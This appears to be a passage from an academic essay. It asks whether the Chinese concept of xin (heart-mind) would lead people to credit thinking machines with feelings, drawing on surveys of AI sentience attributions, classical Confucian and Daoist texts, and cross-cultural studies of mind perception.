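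The strength of the default link may depend on what the machine does. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults in May 2024. By "subjective experience" they meant having perceptions and feelings from one's own point of view. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to perform at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list for which a majority of the researchers thought this.

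The public also expected AI to develop subjective experience as it advanced. The median estimated probability that some AI system had it was 5 percent for 2024, 30 percent for 2034 and 60 percent for 2100. People who saw no connection between a machine's abilities and its feelings would have less reason to expect this, although some respondents may have assumed that engineers would add feeling deliberately. Either way, Americans' low ratings of present machines do not seem to come from a belief that thinking and feeling are unrelated.

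### Other reasons to deny that machines feel

The gap has at least four other plausible causes. People may believe that feeling requires a living body, or they may have learned from decades of computers that machines calculate but show little emotion. They may know that a machine can imitate feelings it does not have. Or they may want to keep feeling as something that sets human beings apart. Each explanation predicts that particular changes to a machine, or to people's relationship with it, will alter how much feeling they credit it with, even if its thinking stays the same. The idea that the gap comes from separating thought from emotion predicts none of these changes.

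Experiments on imagined machines let researchers change one feature at a time. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ladak and Caviola (2025) ran one main and four supplementary experiments, with 3,455 participants in total. They asked people to imagine AI systems that behave, look and function exactly like humans. On average, participants credited even the most advanced of these with about as much consciousness as an ant, and far less than a chimpanzee.

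*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes one of the scenarios. Participants imagined an hour-long video call in the year 2200 with Emma, a warm and friendly new colleague. They then learned that Emma was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed it had real feelings. Even so, 70 percent credited an ant with more feeling than Emma. Neither the study's abstract nor Caviola's description gives the participants' country, so these ratings are evidence about the gap in general and not necessarily about a Western one.

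Participants rated Emma on a single question about "real feelings, emotions, desires, and other internal mental states", so someone who gave a low rating may also have doubted that Emma really thinks. Emma may therefore not be as extreme an example of the agency–experience gap as it might seem. The results that show which changes to the scenario raised the ratings are more informative.

If people believe that feeling requires a living body, they should deny that an artificial being can feel, however well it thinks or expresses emotion. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, showed 201 people a picture of a woman said to work in a health shop. Half read that she was human, and half read that she represented a future robot "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". Participants rated her from 0 to 10 on consciousness, having a soul, empathy and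 the ability to experience meaning. The human averaged 7.0 and the robot 1.7. The less participants regarded the figure as a living organism, the less they credited it with these qualities. However, the word "robot" could have lowered both ratings separately, so the correlation does not prove that participants denied the robot these qualities because they saw it as not alive.

In an experiment that Caviola describes, participants read that a "digital human" had exactly the same capacities for suffering and pleasure as biological humans, yet they credited it with only about half as much sentience. Separating thought from emotion does not easily explain this result, because participants had been told that the digital human had feelings and did not need to infer them from its thinking. Its lack of biology seems a likelier explanation, and many participants in the Emma study also gave that reason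 for their low ratings.

But a living body alone does not seem to be enough. Emma's ratings remained at about the level of an ant when Emma had a biological body but a chip in place of a brain. If biology is what matters, people apparently require a living brain. The belief that feeling needs a body seems weaker in Fiji. Willard and McNamara found that only 3 percent of Fijian Muslims thought that God has a physical body, but on average they placed God near the human level for hunger, fear and material desire. Some may have chosen the middle of the scale because they found the questions inapplicable. Among Fijian Hindus, however, those who credited God with more anger, pain and pleasure were less likely to think that God has a body.

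A simpler explanation is that people have seen machines calculate for decades but show little emotion, so the gap could be a reasonable conclusion from experience. De Freitas and colleagues note that low ratings of today's robots may reflect their real limits. If so, the gap should narrow once machines behave emotionally. Yet Emma behaved exactly like a warm human colleague, and imagining regular contact over a year raised the ratings only slightly. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because people may be bad at predicting how they would react to a real Emma.

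Caviola reports a better test, in which participants played an economic game with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as if it were sentient. Participants could earn more money by "harming" the chatbot. It described its suffering at length and pleaded with them to stop if they did, and expressed gratitude or relief if they did not. The average rating of its capacity to suffer rose only from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 afterwards, on a scale where 100 meant a human capacity. One short game cannot outweigh a lifetime of experience with computers, but the vivid display of emotion changed people's minds very little.

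Participants tended to regard the chatbot's suffering as pretence. People know that feelings can be imitated. A program can imitate a cry of pain without being in pain, but if it imitates a mathematician well enough to produce a correct proof, the proof is still correct. Suspicion of imitation could therefore lead people to discount a machine's emotional displays while still giving it credit for solving problems.

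This explanation predicts that hard-to-fake evidence will persuade people more than emotional behaviour does, and the results partly agree. Ladak and Caviola found higher ratings when the AI was an exact digital copy of a human brain and when experts endorsed its consciousness, although the figures Caviola gives for expert endorsement differ by only about five points out of 100. But ratings also rose when the AI had a physical body and when participants imagined forming an emotional connection with it, neither of which is good evidence that an AI isn't just imitating feeling.

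The remaining explanation is that people deny feeling to machines because they want human beings to stay special, or because they want to use machines without guilt. If so, the same machine should seem to have less of a mind when people gain more by denying it one. A concept of mind, by contrast, should not change with a robot's job. De Freitas and colleagues found that participants who read about perfectly humanlike robots dying in dangerous work were less willing to accept that such robots could understand being harmed. They compare this to earlier research in which people judged kangaroos less capable of suffering when the animals were labeled as food animals.

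But motivated denial of this kind does not obviously produce a gap between ratings of thinking and feeling. Understanding that one is being harmed involves thinking as much as feeling, so people with a motive to deny it may lower their ratings of both. Another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues casts doubt on the strength of the wish to stay special. Two hundred people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who heard that robots could have minds felt a greater threat to human distinctiveness (an average of 5.1 out of 10, compared with 4.1). But they were also more comfortable with robots working in shops and restaurants, and more interested in having one as a companion. De Freitas and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, which has members in many countries, so their findings may not apply specifically to Americans.

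Ladak and Caviola found that ratings rose most when the AI had gradually developed from a human being and had kept that person's memories and psychological traits. No single explanation accounts for this. A belief that feeling requires a living body would not explain it if the final AI is no more biological than Emma. The cause premise does not explain it either, because a human past need not change how well the AI thinks. Participants may have thought that the person's feelings had continued instead of being imitated, or they may have still regarded the AI as one of us.

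People also disagreed sharply about the most advanced systems, with many rating them very low and others very high. According to Caviola, 44 percent of participants believed that AI could never have feelings, 31 percent were unsure, and 25 percent thought it possible. If a shared concept of mind lies behind these judgments, people who hold it still reach very different conclusions.

### Permission without cause

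None of these studies measured how strongly each participant separates thinking from emotion and then tested whether those who separate them most also show the widest gap, so the cause premise has little direct support. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that many Americans' concept of mind at least permits the gap. They can sincerely say that ChatGPT reasons well and feels nothing, which they could not do if they were unable to conceive of thought without feeling. Their reasons for seeing a gap would then come from their beliefs about bodies, imitation and what machines have done so far. This weaker claim is enough for the argument about xin only if the concept of xin makes thinking without feeling hard to conceive for people who use it.

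## What it means to say that heart and mind are one

Whether people who use the concept of xin find thought without feeling hard to conceive depends on the sense in which they take heart and mind to be one. Writers on Chinese thought make at least four different claims in similar words:

- The word claim: one word covers what English speakers call the heart and the mind.
- The organ claim: one organ does both the thinking and the feeling.
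- The harmony claim: people ought to bring their thoughts and feelings into agreement.
- The fusion claim: every act of thinking or knowing is also an act of feeling.

Suppose a viewer accepts that the machine that solved the geometry problem was thinking. If she holds only the word claim, nothing follows about its feelings. The English verb "feel" covers both touching a surface and being sad, but someone who says that a robot hand can feel the edge of a cup does not conclude that it can be sad. She can't infer feeling from the organ claim either, because one organ can have two separable functions, as the tongue does. The harmony claim is about how a person should be, and the machine may fall short of that.

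Only the fusion claim, that all thinking is also feeling, lets someone infer that a machine feels from the fact that it thinks. If the claim is true, a machine's geometry proof involves feeling, whatever the machine is made of. But the claim has to cover all thinking. If it holds only for human beings, or only for thoughts about other people's suffering, it implies nothing about a machine that does geometry.

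### One word

The claim about words has the best evidence. Ning Yu, in a book-length linguistic study of how Chinese speakers conceive of the heart, finds that xin primarily denotes the bodily organ but covers the meanings of both "heart" and "mind". Yu analyses conventional expressions, an essay and several poems, and traces the view behind them, that the heart is the centre of both emotion and thought, to ancient philosophy and traditional medicine.

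Specialists disagree about how much one can infer from the word. Victor Mair (2014), in *Heart-mind*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collected their opinions after a magazine article emphasized that Chinese has one word for heart and mind. Bryan Van Norden, a philosopher who works on early Confucianism, replied that xin in its earliest philosophical use straddles a "supposed dichotomy between emotion and cognition" that Western thinkers entrenched after the Enlightenment. He described it as something like the heart, as the seat of emotions and desires, and something like the mind, as the faculty of perception and cognition. He was thus making both the word claim and the organ claim. Another philosopher, Steve Angle, said he had learned that xin unifies the cognitive and the conative. "Conative" refers to willing and striving, so his formula does not mention emotion.

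Others in the same post thought that people read too much into the word xin. John Lagerwey, who studies Chinese religion, pointed out that the heart also both thinks and feels in the Bible, yet translators write "heart". Robert Eno observed that English speakers mix the two in practice as well. His example was "Her mind quickly grasped the horror of the situation," which describes an emotional reaction rather than reasoning. If mixed usage were enough to show a unified concept of mind, English speakers would have one too, and xin would not show a difference between the cultures.

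Xin may not always have meant both "heart" and "mind" to the same degree. Matt Anderson searched some of the oldest Chinese texts for passages where it might mean an organ of thought. In the great majority of his examples it clearly did not mean anything like "mind", and even the best candidates fitted "will" or "aspiration" better. However, Mair cites the linguist Axel Schuessler, who finds both "heart" and "mind" in the earliest uses. By the fourth century BCE, the connection with thinking was explicit. The Confucian philosopher Mengzi (Mencius) says, in James Legge's translation, "To the mind belongs the office of thinking."

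### One organ

Mengzi's remark is about what the organ does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a separate Chinese term for each activity that classical thinkers attributed to xin, such as *si* for thinking, *qing* for moods and emotions, and *yu* for desire. This is good evidence for the organ claim, at least for the thinkers who used xin in this way.

Vocabulary doesn't settle whether thinking and feeling were one activity. English has separate words for buying and selling, yet every purchase is also a sale, so separate words for thinking and feeling wouldn't show that they were separate activities. A shared organ doesn't show that they were one activity, either. The texts also vary in what they assign to xin. The *Mozi*, which sets out the views of an early rival school to the Confucians, discusses many of the same questions in terms of knowing, without relying on xin. The Daoist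 *Zhuangzi* lists joy, anger, sorrow and happiness and says that nobody knows where they come from. The encyclopedia notes that the passage pointedly avoids attributing them to the heart-mind.

The organ claim often comes up in a different dispute, about whether early Chinese thinkers separated mind from body. In a statistical study of surviving texts from before 221 BCE, *The Prevalence of Mind–Body Dualism in Early China* (2011), Slingerland and Chudek found that writers regularly contrasted xin, alone among the organs, with the physical body. In *Mind and Body in Early China* (2018), Slingerland argues that this kind of "weak" dualism, which sees a difference in quality between mind and body, is universal among humans. Even if he is right, people can separate mind from body without separating reason from emotion. But Slingerland and Chudek also report that during the Warring States period,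 roughly the two and a half centuries before 221 BCE, writers came to associate xin less with emotions and more with higher cognition. That finding does bear on the unity premise, because it suggests that writers were increasingly separating the two in the period that the premise's defenders cite. Klein and Klein, in *Did the Chinese Have a Change of Heart?*, object that differences of genre produce most of this change and that the measure of dualism may be misleading. They add that the dates of the texts are extremely controversial, which makes a change over time hard to establish.

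### Harmony as a goal

Confucian writers often describe thought and feeling as working together, but many of these passages present this as something people achieve. The *Zhongyong*, or *Doctrine of the Mean*, a short Confucian classic, describes equilibrium as the state before pleasure, anger, sorrow and joy arise. Harmony follows if these feelings, once they arise, "each and all attain due measure and degree" (Wing-tsit Chan's translation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Emotions in Early Chinese Philosophy*). On this account, feelings come and go, and they can exceed their proper measure.

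The work can take decades. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that he set his heart-mind on learning at fifteen, but could follow its desires without overstepping the boundaries only at seventy. Presumably he knew many of the boundaries well before then and still wanted things beyond them.

Xunzi, a later Confucian of the third century BCE, thought people needed outside help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, he believed that ancient sages had created ritual and music to give emotions a suitable form. The three years of mourning for a parent, for example, let people express deep grief that could otherwise disable them. He wanted people to be mindful of their impulses without extinguishing them.

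Advice of this kind makes sense only if heart and mind can be out of harmony. If every thought were already a feeling, nobody would need decades of practice to join the two. A defender of the fusion claim could reply that each state of mind is both a thought and a feeling, and that cultivation brings conflicting states into line with one another. This reply is coherent, so the harmony claim does not refute the fusion claim, but it does not support the fusion claim either. Someone who knows Chinese philosophy mainly as a tradition that teaches people to balance head and heart therefore has no reason to expect feeling in a machine.

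### Hansen's case for fusion

Chad Hansen gives the strongest general support for the fusion claim in *Philosophy of Mind in China*. He argues that classical Chinese psychology did not contrast cognitive states, such as ideas and beliefs, with affective ones, such as desires and emotions. He says the classical texts also lack the pairs of beliefs and desires that Western philosophers use to explain action. On his account, the heart-mind takes in a situation, categorises what it finds, and acts on the result. For example, someone who has learned how to treat elders must be able to tell who counts as an elder and what counts as the right behaviour, and recognising an elder then triggers that behaviour.

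Hansen's evidence is partly grammatical. Classical Chinese had no standard form for "he believes that it is good". The nearest equivalents were closer to "he goods it" or "with regard to it, he deems good". The basic terms of judgment were *shi*, which meant both "this" and "right" and expressed assent, and *fei*, which meant both "not this" and "wrong" and expressed dissent. Classifying something therefore also meant taking a stand for or against it. The sinologist Christoph Harbsmeier says in Mair's post that the Chinese were very late to find a term that separates the intellectual part of thinking from the emotional.

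Hansen describes the heart-mind as a set of dispositions to make distinctions that guide action. This resembles Slote's view that to believe a claim is to favour it, and the chess program may be a counterexample here too, since a program that ranks moves has such dispositions whether or not it feels anything.

Lacking a contrast is also different from believing that two things always go together. Some languages have one word for blue and green, but their speakers don't learn from it that everything blue is also green. A commenter on Mair's post similarly objects to saying that xin "combines" or "unites" heart and mind. The commenter argues that English has a distinction that Chinese lacks, and that describing xin as joining two halves already assumes the English division.

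The inference premise holds that people move from judging that a machine thinks to judging that it feels. People who did not distinguish thinking from feeling could not make that inference. They might give the same answer when asked whether a machine thinks and whether it feels, but only because they would understand both as the same question. Chinese speakers today have separate words for thinking and feeling, so if the concept of xin (heart-mind) affects their ratings, it probably does so through a belief that the two are connected.

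It is also doubtful that all classical writers lacked the contrast. The *Zhuangzi* describes a sage who has the shape of a man but is without *qing*. If *qing* means emotion here, the writer could imagine someone who knows how to live but has no emotions, which the fusion claim rules out. But the translation is uncertain. The *Emotions* entry reports that the sinologist A. C. Graham took *qing* in texts of this period to mean "the facts" or what is genuine, and that other scholars find emotional meanings in some of the same texts.

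### The child at the well

The most famous example of knowing and feeling occurring together comes from Mengzi. He says that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, distress and compassion. He regards compassion as one of four inborn "sprouts", dispositions that can grow into virtues if people cultivate them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the heart-mind breaks the onlooker's response into parts. She recognises that someone is about to suffer, feels alarm, and has an impulse to prevent the fall. To act on the impulse, she also has to work out what to do, which takes thought and some knowledge of the world. Her alarm depends on the recognition, since without it she would have nothing to be alarmed about. The fusion claim also requires that she could not have the recognition without the alarm.

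This reading has some merit. If an onlooker could report the child's distance from the edge and the depth of the well but felt nothing, many people would say that he had not really grasped the danger. On this view, seeing a child as in danger already includes seeing that somebody must step in, and a person cannot see that without feeling. The encyclopedia supports this reading when it says that emotions are part of what makes up the sprouts, and that the leading part of a person is both cognitive and affective.

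But the same entry also says that compassion starts with the recognition, which suggests that one causes the other. It compares reflection, reasoning and emotion to partners, which implies that they can separate. Mengzi also gives the heart-mind's sense of right and wrong its own sprout, which grows into wisdom, while compassion grows into human-heartedness. The sense of right and wrong helps the other sprouts by identifying who is suffering or which acts are shameful. This looks more like cooperation between distinguishable capacities than a single act.

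Another episode in the *Mengzi* suggests that a person can know about suffering and not be moved. King Xuan once saw an ox being led to ritual slaughter, could not bear its trembling, and ordered a sheep to take its place. His people thought he was being stingy. Mengzi tells the king that his real motive was compassion, and asks why his kindness reaches animals but not his own subjects. The king already knows that his subjects can suffer. Mengzi is trying to make him feel something about it, which would be pointless if the knowledge and the feeling were the same thing. A defender of fusion could say that the king's knowledge was incomplete until he felt it, as with the cold onlooker at the well. But this uses "knowledge" in a more demanding sense than usual, and a survey respondent could easily agree that a machine thinks without agreeing that it has knowledge of that kind.

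When someone asks Mengzi whether a man may break the rule against touching his sister-in-law if she is drowning, he replies that only a wolf would fail to save her. A wolf can presumably see a woman in the water, so what it lacks is compassion.

The example of the well also covers only one kind of thought. Even if nobody can fully recognise a child's danger without alarm, people may still be able to recognise that two triangles are congruent without any emotion. The *Emotions* entry gives the belief that one plus one equals two as a typical example, in Western philosophy, of a cognitive state without feeling. Its examples of the broader role that Chinese philosophers gave to emotion concern love for one's parents, the performance of ritual and care for others. Someone who learned from Mengzi that moral perception involves feeling might therefore expect feeling from a machine that seemed to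 care for children, but would have no particular reason to expect it from one that proves theorems.

### Approval and desire in Xunzi

Xunzi comes much closer to separating the heart-mind's functions, because he defines feeling and deliberation separately and describes how one relates to the other. Sung examines these definitions in *Yu in the Xunzi*. *Qing* are the inborn feelings of like and dislike, delight and anger, sorrow and joy, and desire is a response of these feelings. Deliberation occurs when a certain disposition is present and "the heart makes a choice on its behalf", in a translation by Eric Hutton that Sung quotes.

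Xunzi applies the distinction to the choice between life and death, in a passage that Tai's *Xunzi on Human Nature and Human Mind* quotes in a modified version of John Knoblock's translation. People desire life and dislike death above all else, yet a person may choose to die. Xunzi says that she still desires life and has not come to desire death, but her mind does not approve of prolonging her life. A person may also have very strong desires that she does not act on "because the mind stops them". Or her desire may be too weak to move her, and she acts because her mind orders it. He concludes that whether a society is orderly depends on what people's minds approve rather than on how many desires they have.

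Approval and desire can each be strong when the other is weak. One would expect this from an organ with separable functions, but the fusion claim doesn't predict it unless approval is itself a kind of feeling. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Van Norden takes approval to be independent of desire, while David Wong argues that it must have some basis in desire. If Wong is right, a being with no desires could not approve of anything, so someone who accepted that a machine deliberates as people do would have a reason to credit it with desires. Van Norden's view would not give her that reason.

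Sung reads the passage as keeping the heart-mind closely connected to feeling but distinct from it. She argues that desire cannot cause action by itself. It supplies a reason, and the heart-mind chooses in light of it, much as a ruler listens to ministers but alone decides what the government does. She also cites Xunzi's advice that someone who sees a desirable thing should carefully consider what might be detestable about it. Sung notes that this implies some of the relevant feelings have not yet arisen when the person deliberates; the person is predicting them. A machine could also predict that a meal would please someone, or that a loss would hurt, without being pleased or hurt.

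None of this makes Xunzi a Western rationalist. Dan Robins, in *Xúnzǐ on Desire*, argues that Xunzi does not describe a struggle between reason and passion, because desire and approval are not rival forces. Robins compares desire to the hunger of someone busy writing a philosophy paper, who takes it as a sign that his body needs food and decides to keep working. Another scholar replied that if desires had no force, the heart-mind would have nothing to stop. Xunzi also says that the heart-mind likes benefit, just as the eyes like beautiful colours, so it never merely calculates. But a heart-mind that has likings can still make judgments that are not likings, so the fact that it always has some feelings is not enough to establish the unity premise.

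Another passage in Xunzi comes closer to supporting the argument about machines. In his chapter on ritual, he writes that every living thing with blood and *qi*, or vital energy, has awareness, and in Hutton's translation, "of those that have awareness, none fails to love its own kind". His evidence is that birds and beasts become distressed when they lose their flock or herd and try to rejoin it. He adds that humans have the greatest awareness of all such creatures, so their feeling for their parents lasts until they die.

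This claim is weaker than the fusion claim, because awareness and love could be two different things that always occur together. It would still allow someone to infer feeling from awareness, and even to expect more feeling where there is more awareness. If a person applied the rule to everything, her ratings of thinking and feeling would be strongly correlated. But Xunzi states it only for creatures with blood and *qi*, and he supports it with the behaviour of animals. A machine has no blood and no parents, so someone who accepts the rule would still have to decide whether it extends to machines.

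## Whether Chinese speakers today group thinking with feeling

According to the transmission premise, people in China today who use the word xin judge minds with a concept like that of Mengzi and Xunzi, even if they have read neither. Researchers can test this indirectly by looking at how people group mental capacities. If people regard thinking and feeling as the work of one faculty, they should mostly credit the same beings with memory and planning as with love and joy. In a factor analysis of Chinese answers, these capacities should then form one group, or at least lie closer together than in American answers.

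### The five-country study

Weisman and colleagues came closest to testing this in their 2021 interviews with 711 adults and 693 children aged six to twelve in five countries. They asked short questions, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. According to UMass Amherst, where one member of the team works, the questions covered objects, technologies, animals and spiritual beings, including a rock, a cell phone, a beetle, a child and a ghost. Sloat reports in *The psychological concept that may change how you process your emotions* that the team approached adults in public places such as bus stations and asked for five minutes of their time. The team recruited most of the children through elementary schools.

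Weisman chose childlike questions so that she could study ideas about mind and body without asking people to philosophise. This method suits the transmission premise because someone asked about xin might repeat what she learned at school about ancient thinkers, but to decide whether a beetle can feel love, she has to use her own concept of mind.

While participants everywhere separated cognition from bodily sensation, the place of social and emotional abilities varied, as the table shows for adults.

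| Country | Social and emotional abilities |
|---|---|
| United States | A separate third group |
| Thailand | A separate third group |
| China | A separate third group |
| Ghana | Closer to the mind, including love and pride |
| Vanuatu | Divided: pride with bodily sensation, happiness with cognition |

*Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (Neldner, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Chinese result as Sloat does. One group contained bodily experiences such as pain and tiredness, another social and emotional experiences, and a third remembering, planning and communicating.

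Chinese adults kept planning and memory apart from love and pride, and their three groups of mental capacities resembled the American ones. This is direct evidence against the transmission premise. The adults who came closest to joining emotion with thought lived in Ghana, where no tradition of xin could explain it. If grouping emotion with thought made people more willing to credit a thinking machine with feeling, we would expect to see that effect in Ghana before China.

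The researchers' explanations for the differences also have little to do with ancient philosophy. According to UMass Amherst, they linked ideas about the mind in Ghana to a need to protect one's private inner life from malevolent people, and ideas in Vanuatu to a need to promote social harmony.

The children's answers offer more support for the premise. In each country, children resembled local adults most in how they separated mind from body and least in how they understood emotions. This suggests that people learn how to classify emotions from those around them, and such learning could pass a concept from one generation to the next. But Chinese children seem to grow up to classify thoughts and feelings in much the same way as American children do.

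Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, object that Weisman and colleagues used a simplified interview and did not adequately test whether their model fits every country equally well. Without such a test, the groupings of capacities may look alike in China and the United States even if people in the two countries understood the questions somewhat differently. Weisman and colleagues' samples were also modest for a factor analysis, averaging about 140 adults per country.

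The Chinese participants may not represent people with the closest ties to the classical tradition. *To Believe Is Not to Think*, which reports other research from the same project and countries, describes its Chinese participants as religiously unaffiliated. Practising Buddhists or people with a Confucian education might group capacities differently. But if only they did, the premise would not apply to most people who answer questionnaires about AI.

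The groups also don't show how much feeling Chinese adults credited to the cell phone. If every Chinese participant had rated every being one point higher on every emotion, the correlations between capacities, and therefore the groups, would have been the same. The study counts against the idea that Chinese adults group thought with emotion, but it doesn't show that they see the same gap between thought and emotion in machines as Americans do.

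### Japanese ratings of robots and supercomputers

According to *Divergent Conceptualization of Embodied Emotions in the English and Chinese Languages* (Zhou, Critchley and colleagues, 2022), a traditional view in China, Korea and Japan is that mind and emotion are located in the heart. The Japanese word *kokoro*, like xin, covers both heart and mind, and is usually written with the same character.

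Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, surveyed 500 Japanese people aged 17 to 75. Participants rated a friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god on the 18 capacities from the 2007 survey and on 21 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as cold and warm. The adjectives were meant to capture people's impressions of a machine, since a lifelike robot may seem hungry to someone who knows that it cannot be.

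Takahashi and colleagues found two main dimensions in the responses to each questionnaire. In the adjective ratings, they called the dimensions "emotion" (55 percent of the variance) and "intelligence" (14 percent). In the capacity ratings, they matched the dimensions to experience (63 percent) and agency (12 percent).

The separation was less clear than the labels suggest. The adjective "intelligent" loaded more strongly on the emotion dimension (0.63) than on the intelligence dimension (0.49). In the capacity ratings, thought loaded 0.78 on experience and 0.42 on agency. All 18 capacities loaded strongly on experience, so this dimension looks more like a general scale from no mind to full mind than a measure of experience alone. The agency dimension mainly contrasted planning and memory with hunger and pain, with emotions such as pride and joy in between.

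Multiplying and adding the loadings, as with the 2007 data, gives rough correlations of 0.75 between thought and planning, 0.59 between thought and joy, and 0.29 between thought and hunger. These Japanese respondents therefore linked thought much more closely to joy than to hunger, which is some support for a connection between thought and emotion. The 2007 loadings implied a closer connection, with a correlation of 0.95 between thought and pleasure, compared with 0.57 in the Japanese data. This does not mean that Americans link thought and emotion more closely, because the 2007 study averaged over many people before looking for dimensions, and the Japanese list had only seven beings, two of them machines.

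Takahashi and colleagues also report that the robot and the supercomputer scored higher on agency than an adult human. They suggest that Japanese people may attribute stronger agency to machines than Westerners do, possibly because of animism. But the way they calculated agency may explain much of this result. Hunger loaded −0.57 on the agency dimension and pain −0.52, so a being scores higher on agency when respondents think it cannot feel hunger or pain. A supercomputer could score above a friend even if respondents considered the friend a slightly better planner. The high agency scores may partly reflect a denial of bodily feeling, which is the opposite of what the argument about xin predicts.

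### Feeling without thinking

Other cross-cultural research shows that people can readily separate feeling from thinking, but it concerns beings that feel without thinking much, namely animals. Neldner and colleagues interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults in 33 communities across 15 countries. The children and adolescents included 83 in China. Local interviewers asked whether animals have thoughts, whether they have feelings, and whether these are like those of humans.

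Children were more likely to say that animals have feelings than that they have thoughts. In the researchers' statistical model, a child of average age, almost 11, had a 97 percent chance of saying that animals have feelings and an 88 percent chance of saying that they have thoughts. The difference was much larger when children were asked whether animals feel and think as humans do, with a 65 percent chance of a yes for feeling and 9 percent for thinking.

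The differences ran in the same direction in every community, including the Chinese ones. But the model used data from all the communities to estimate each one's result, so the Chinese estimates partly reflect answers from elsewhere. The adults' answers followed a similar pattern when they compared animals with humans, though the researchers interviewed at most about ten adults in each community.

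People make a similar separation when they think about how children develop. In *How Does the Mind Grow* (2026), Meng, Oguni and colleagues asked adults in Australia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States when a person first becomes capable of each of 40 things. In all six countries, the answers formed two dimensions: one that people expected to develop early, which included seeing, fear, hunger and pain, and one they expected to develop later, which included reasoning, holding beliefs, self-restraint and pride.

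Pride grouped with reasoning rather than with fear, so people did not simply divide emotion from thought. Perhaps they think that a child cannot be proud before she can judge her own achievements. On that explanation, pride depends on thought, whereas the inference premise requires that a being have feelings before it can think.

Meng and colleagues studied six countries, but they had no Chinese sample, and Japan was the only East Asian country. The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children's Minds Grow* reports that Meng expected cultural differences and was surprised not to find them. But he says six countries are too few to show that the pattern is universal.

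He also says in Nagoya University's *Born with or learned* that people seem to perceive one structure of mind when they compare different beings, such as humans and robots, and another when they think about how a mind develops. This matters for the other studies because, if the structure changes with the question, a factor analysis cannot uncover a single concept that a person has inherited and applies everywhere. A Chinese respondent might separate emotion from memory when she judges a beetle but connect them when she thinks about her grandmother.

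These studies show that people do not treat thinking and feeling as one indivisible capacity, but not that people can easily accept thinking without feeling. Someone can believe that a frog feels fear but has no thoughts, and also believe that anything with thoughts must have feelings. The argument about xin depends only on the second belief, so evidence about animals and babies does not test its central step.

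### What words reveal

Researchers can also look for the concept in language, which lets them study far more people than they could interview. In *The 3d Mind Model Characterizes How People Understand Mental States Across Modern and Historical Cultures*, Thornton, Wolf and colleagues examined words for mental states in 163 million English-language tweets from 57 countries, billions of words from web pages in 17 languages, and texts from four historical societies spanning more than two thousand years. They tested a model that places every mental state on three scales, which are how rational or emotional it is, how much it affects other people, and how negative or positive it is.

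Thornton and colleagues conclude that the model describes how people in both modern and historical cultures understand mental states. A scale from rational to emotional puts reasoning and anger at opposite ends, which fits poorly with the idea that some cultures treat them as the same kind of thing.

But the tweets are poor evidence about Chinese speakers, because people writing in English use English categories. The analysis of other languages measures only how similar words are in meaning, and two states can be far apart in meaning yet still depend on each other. "Hunter" and "prey" have nearly opposite meanings, but nothing can be prey unless something hunts it. Similarly, a large distance between "reasoning" and "feeling" would not show that people think one can exist without the other.

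Modern Mandarin offers evidence for both sides. Many everyday words for emotion contain *xin*, such as *kaixin* ("happy", literally "open heart") and *shangxin* ("sad", literally "wounded heart"). So do words for attention and thought, such as *xiaoxin* ("careful", literally "small heart") and *xinsuan* ("mental arithmetic", literally "heart calculation"). But these words are weak evidence that speakers group thinking with feeling, since *xinsuan* contains *xin* even though arithmetic involves little emotion.

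The common verb *xiang* is better evidence for a link. It can mean to think, to want to do something, or to miss someone. A Chinese speaker who uses it about a machine might therefore be suggesting that the machine does more than calculate. Mandarin also has *sikao*, which means to think deliberately, not to want or to miss. Even people with the same concept of mind may answer differently depending on whether a researcher asks if a machine can *xiang* or if it can *sikao*.

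*Xin* covers both thinking and feeling, but Chinese also has words that distinguish them. *Lixing* means "reason" or "rational", while *ganqing* means "feeling" or "affection". Speakers contrast people who are *lixing* with people who are *ganxing*, or led by their feelings, much as English speakers contrast the head with the heart. They also use the word for the brain, *nao*, to talk about thinking. For example, *dong naojin*, roughly "to move one's brain", means to think hard.

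The words for machines draw on this vocabulary of brains and intelligence. A common word for a computer is *diannao*, "electric brain". Artificial intelligence is *rengong zhineng*, from *rengong* ("artificial") and *zhineng* ("intelligence"). *Zhineng* is also the "smart" in the Chinese word for a smartphone. The term for AI does not contain xin, so a Chinese speaker can discuss whether an AI is intelligent without using a word that suggests a heart.

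It would be inconsistent to dismiss *xinsuan* (mental arithmetic, literally "heart calculation") as a dead metaphor and then treat *diannao* (computer, literally "electric brain") as proof that Chinese speakers locate thought only in the brain. People use both words without thinking about their parts. Similarly, the first character of *xinpian* (microchip) contains the character for heart, but this is hardly a reason to think that people credit chips with emotion. Modern vocabulary does let speakers talk about thinking and feeling separately, so the language does not force the classical concept on them.

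Chinese expressions for emotion may even make people less willing to credit machines with feeling. Zhou and colleagues collected words and idioms for fear, anger, sadness and joy from dictionaries, websites and four classic Chinese novels, and compared them with English ones. Chinese expressions for fear often describe the heart, gallbladder or liver as trembling, splitting or dropping. English expressions refer less often to internal organs and more often to reactions such as shaking.

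Anyone who took the Chinese idioms literally would regard fear as something that happens in living organs, which machines lack. Zhou and colleagues studied expressions, not speakers' beliefs, so it is unclear whether anyone reasons this way. A heart-centred vocabulary could support the inference "it thinks, so it must feel" or "it has no heart, so it cannot feel", and the vocabulary alone gives no reason to expect one over the other.

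### Telling apart and requiring

A defender of the argument can reply that the five-country study, like the 2007 survey, shows which capacities people tell apart but not whether they think one requires another. Suppose a respondent named Mei believes that nothing can think unless it also feels. She rates four beings from 1 to 7.

| | Thinking | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 |
| Beetle | 1 | 4 |
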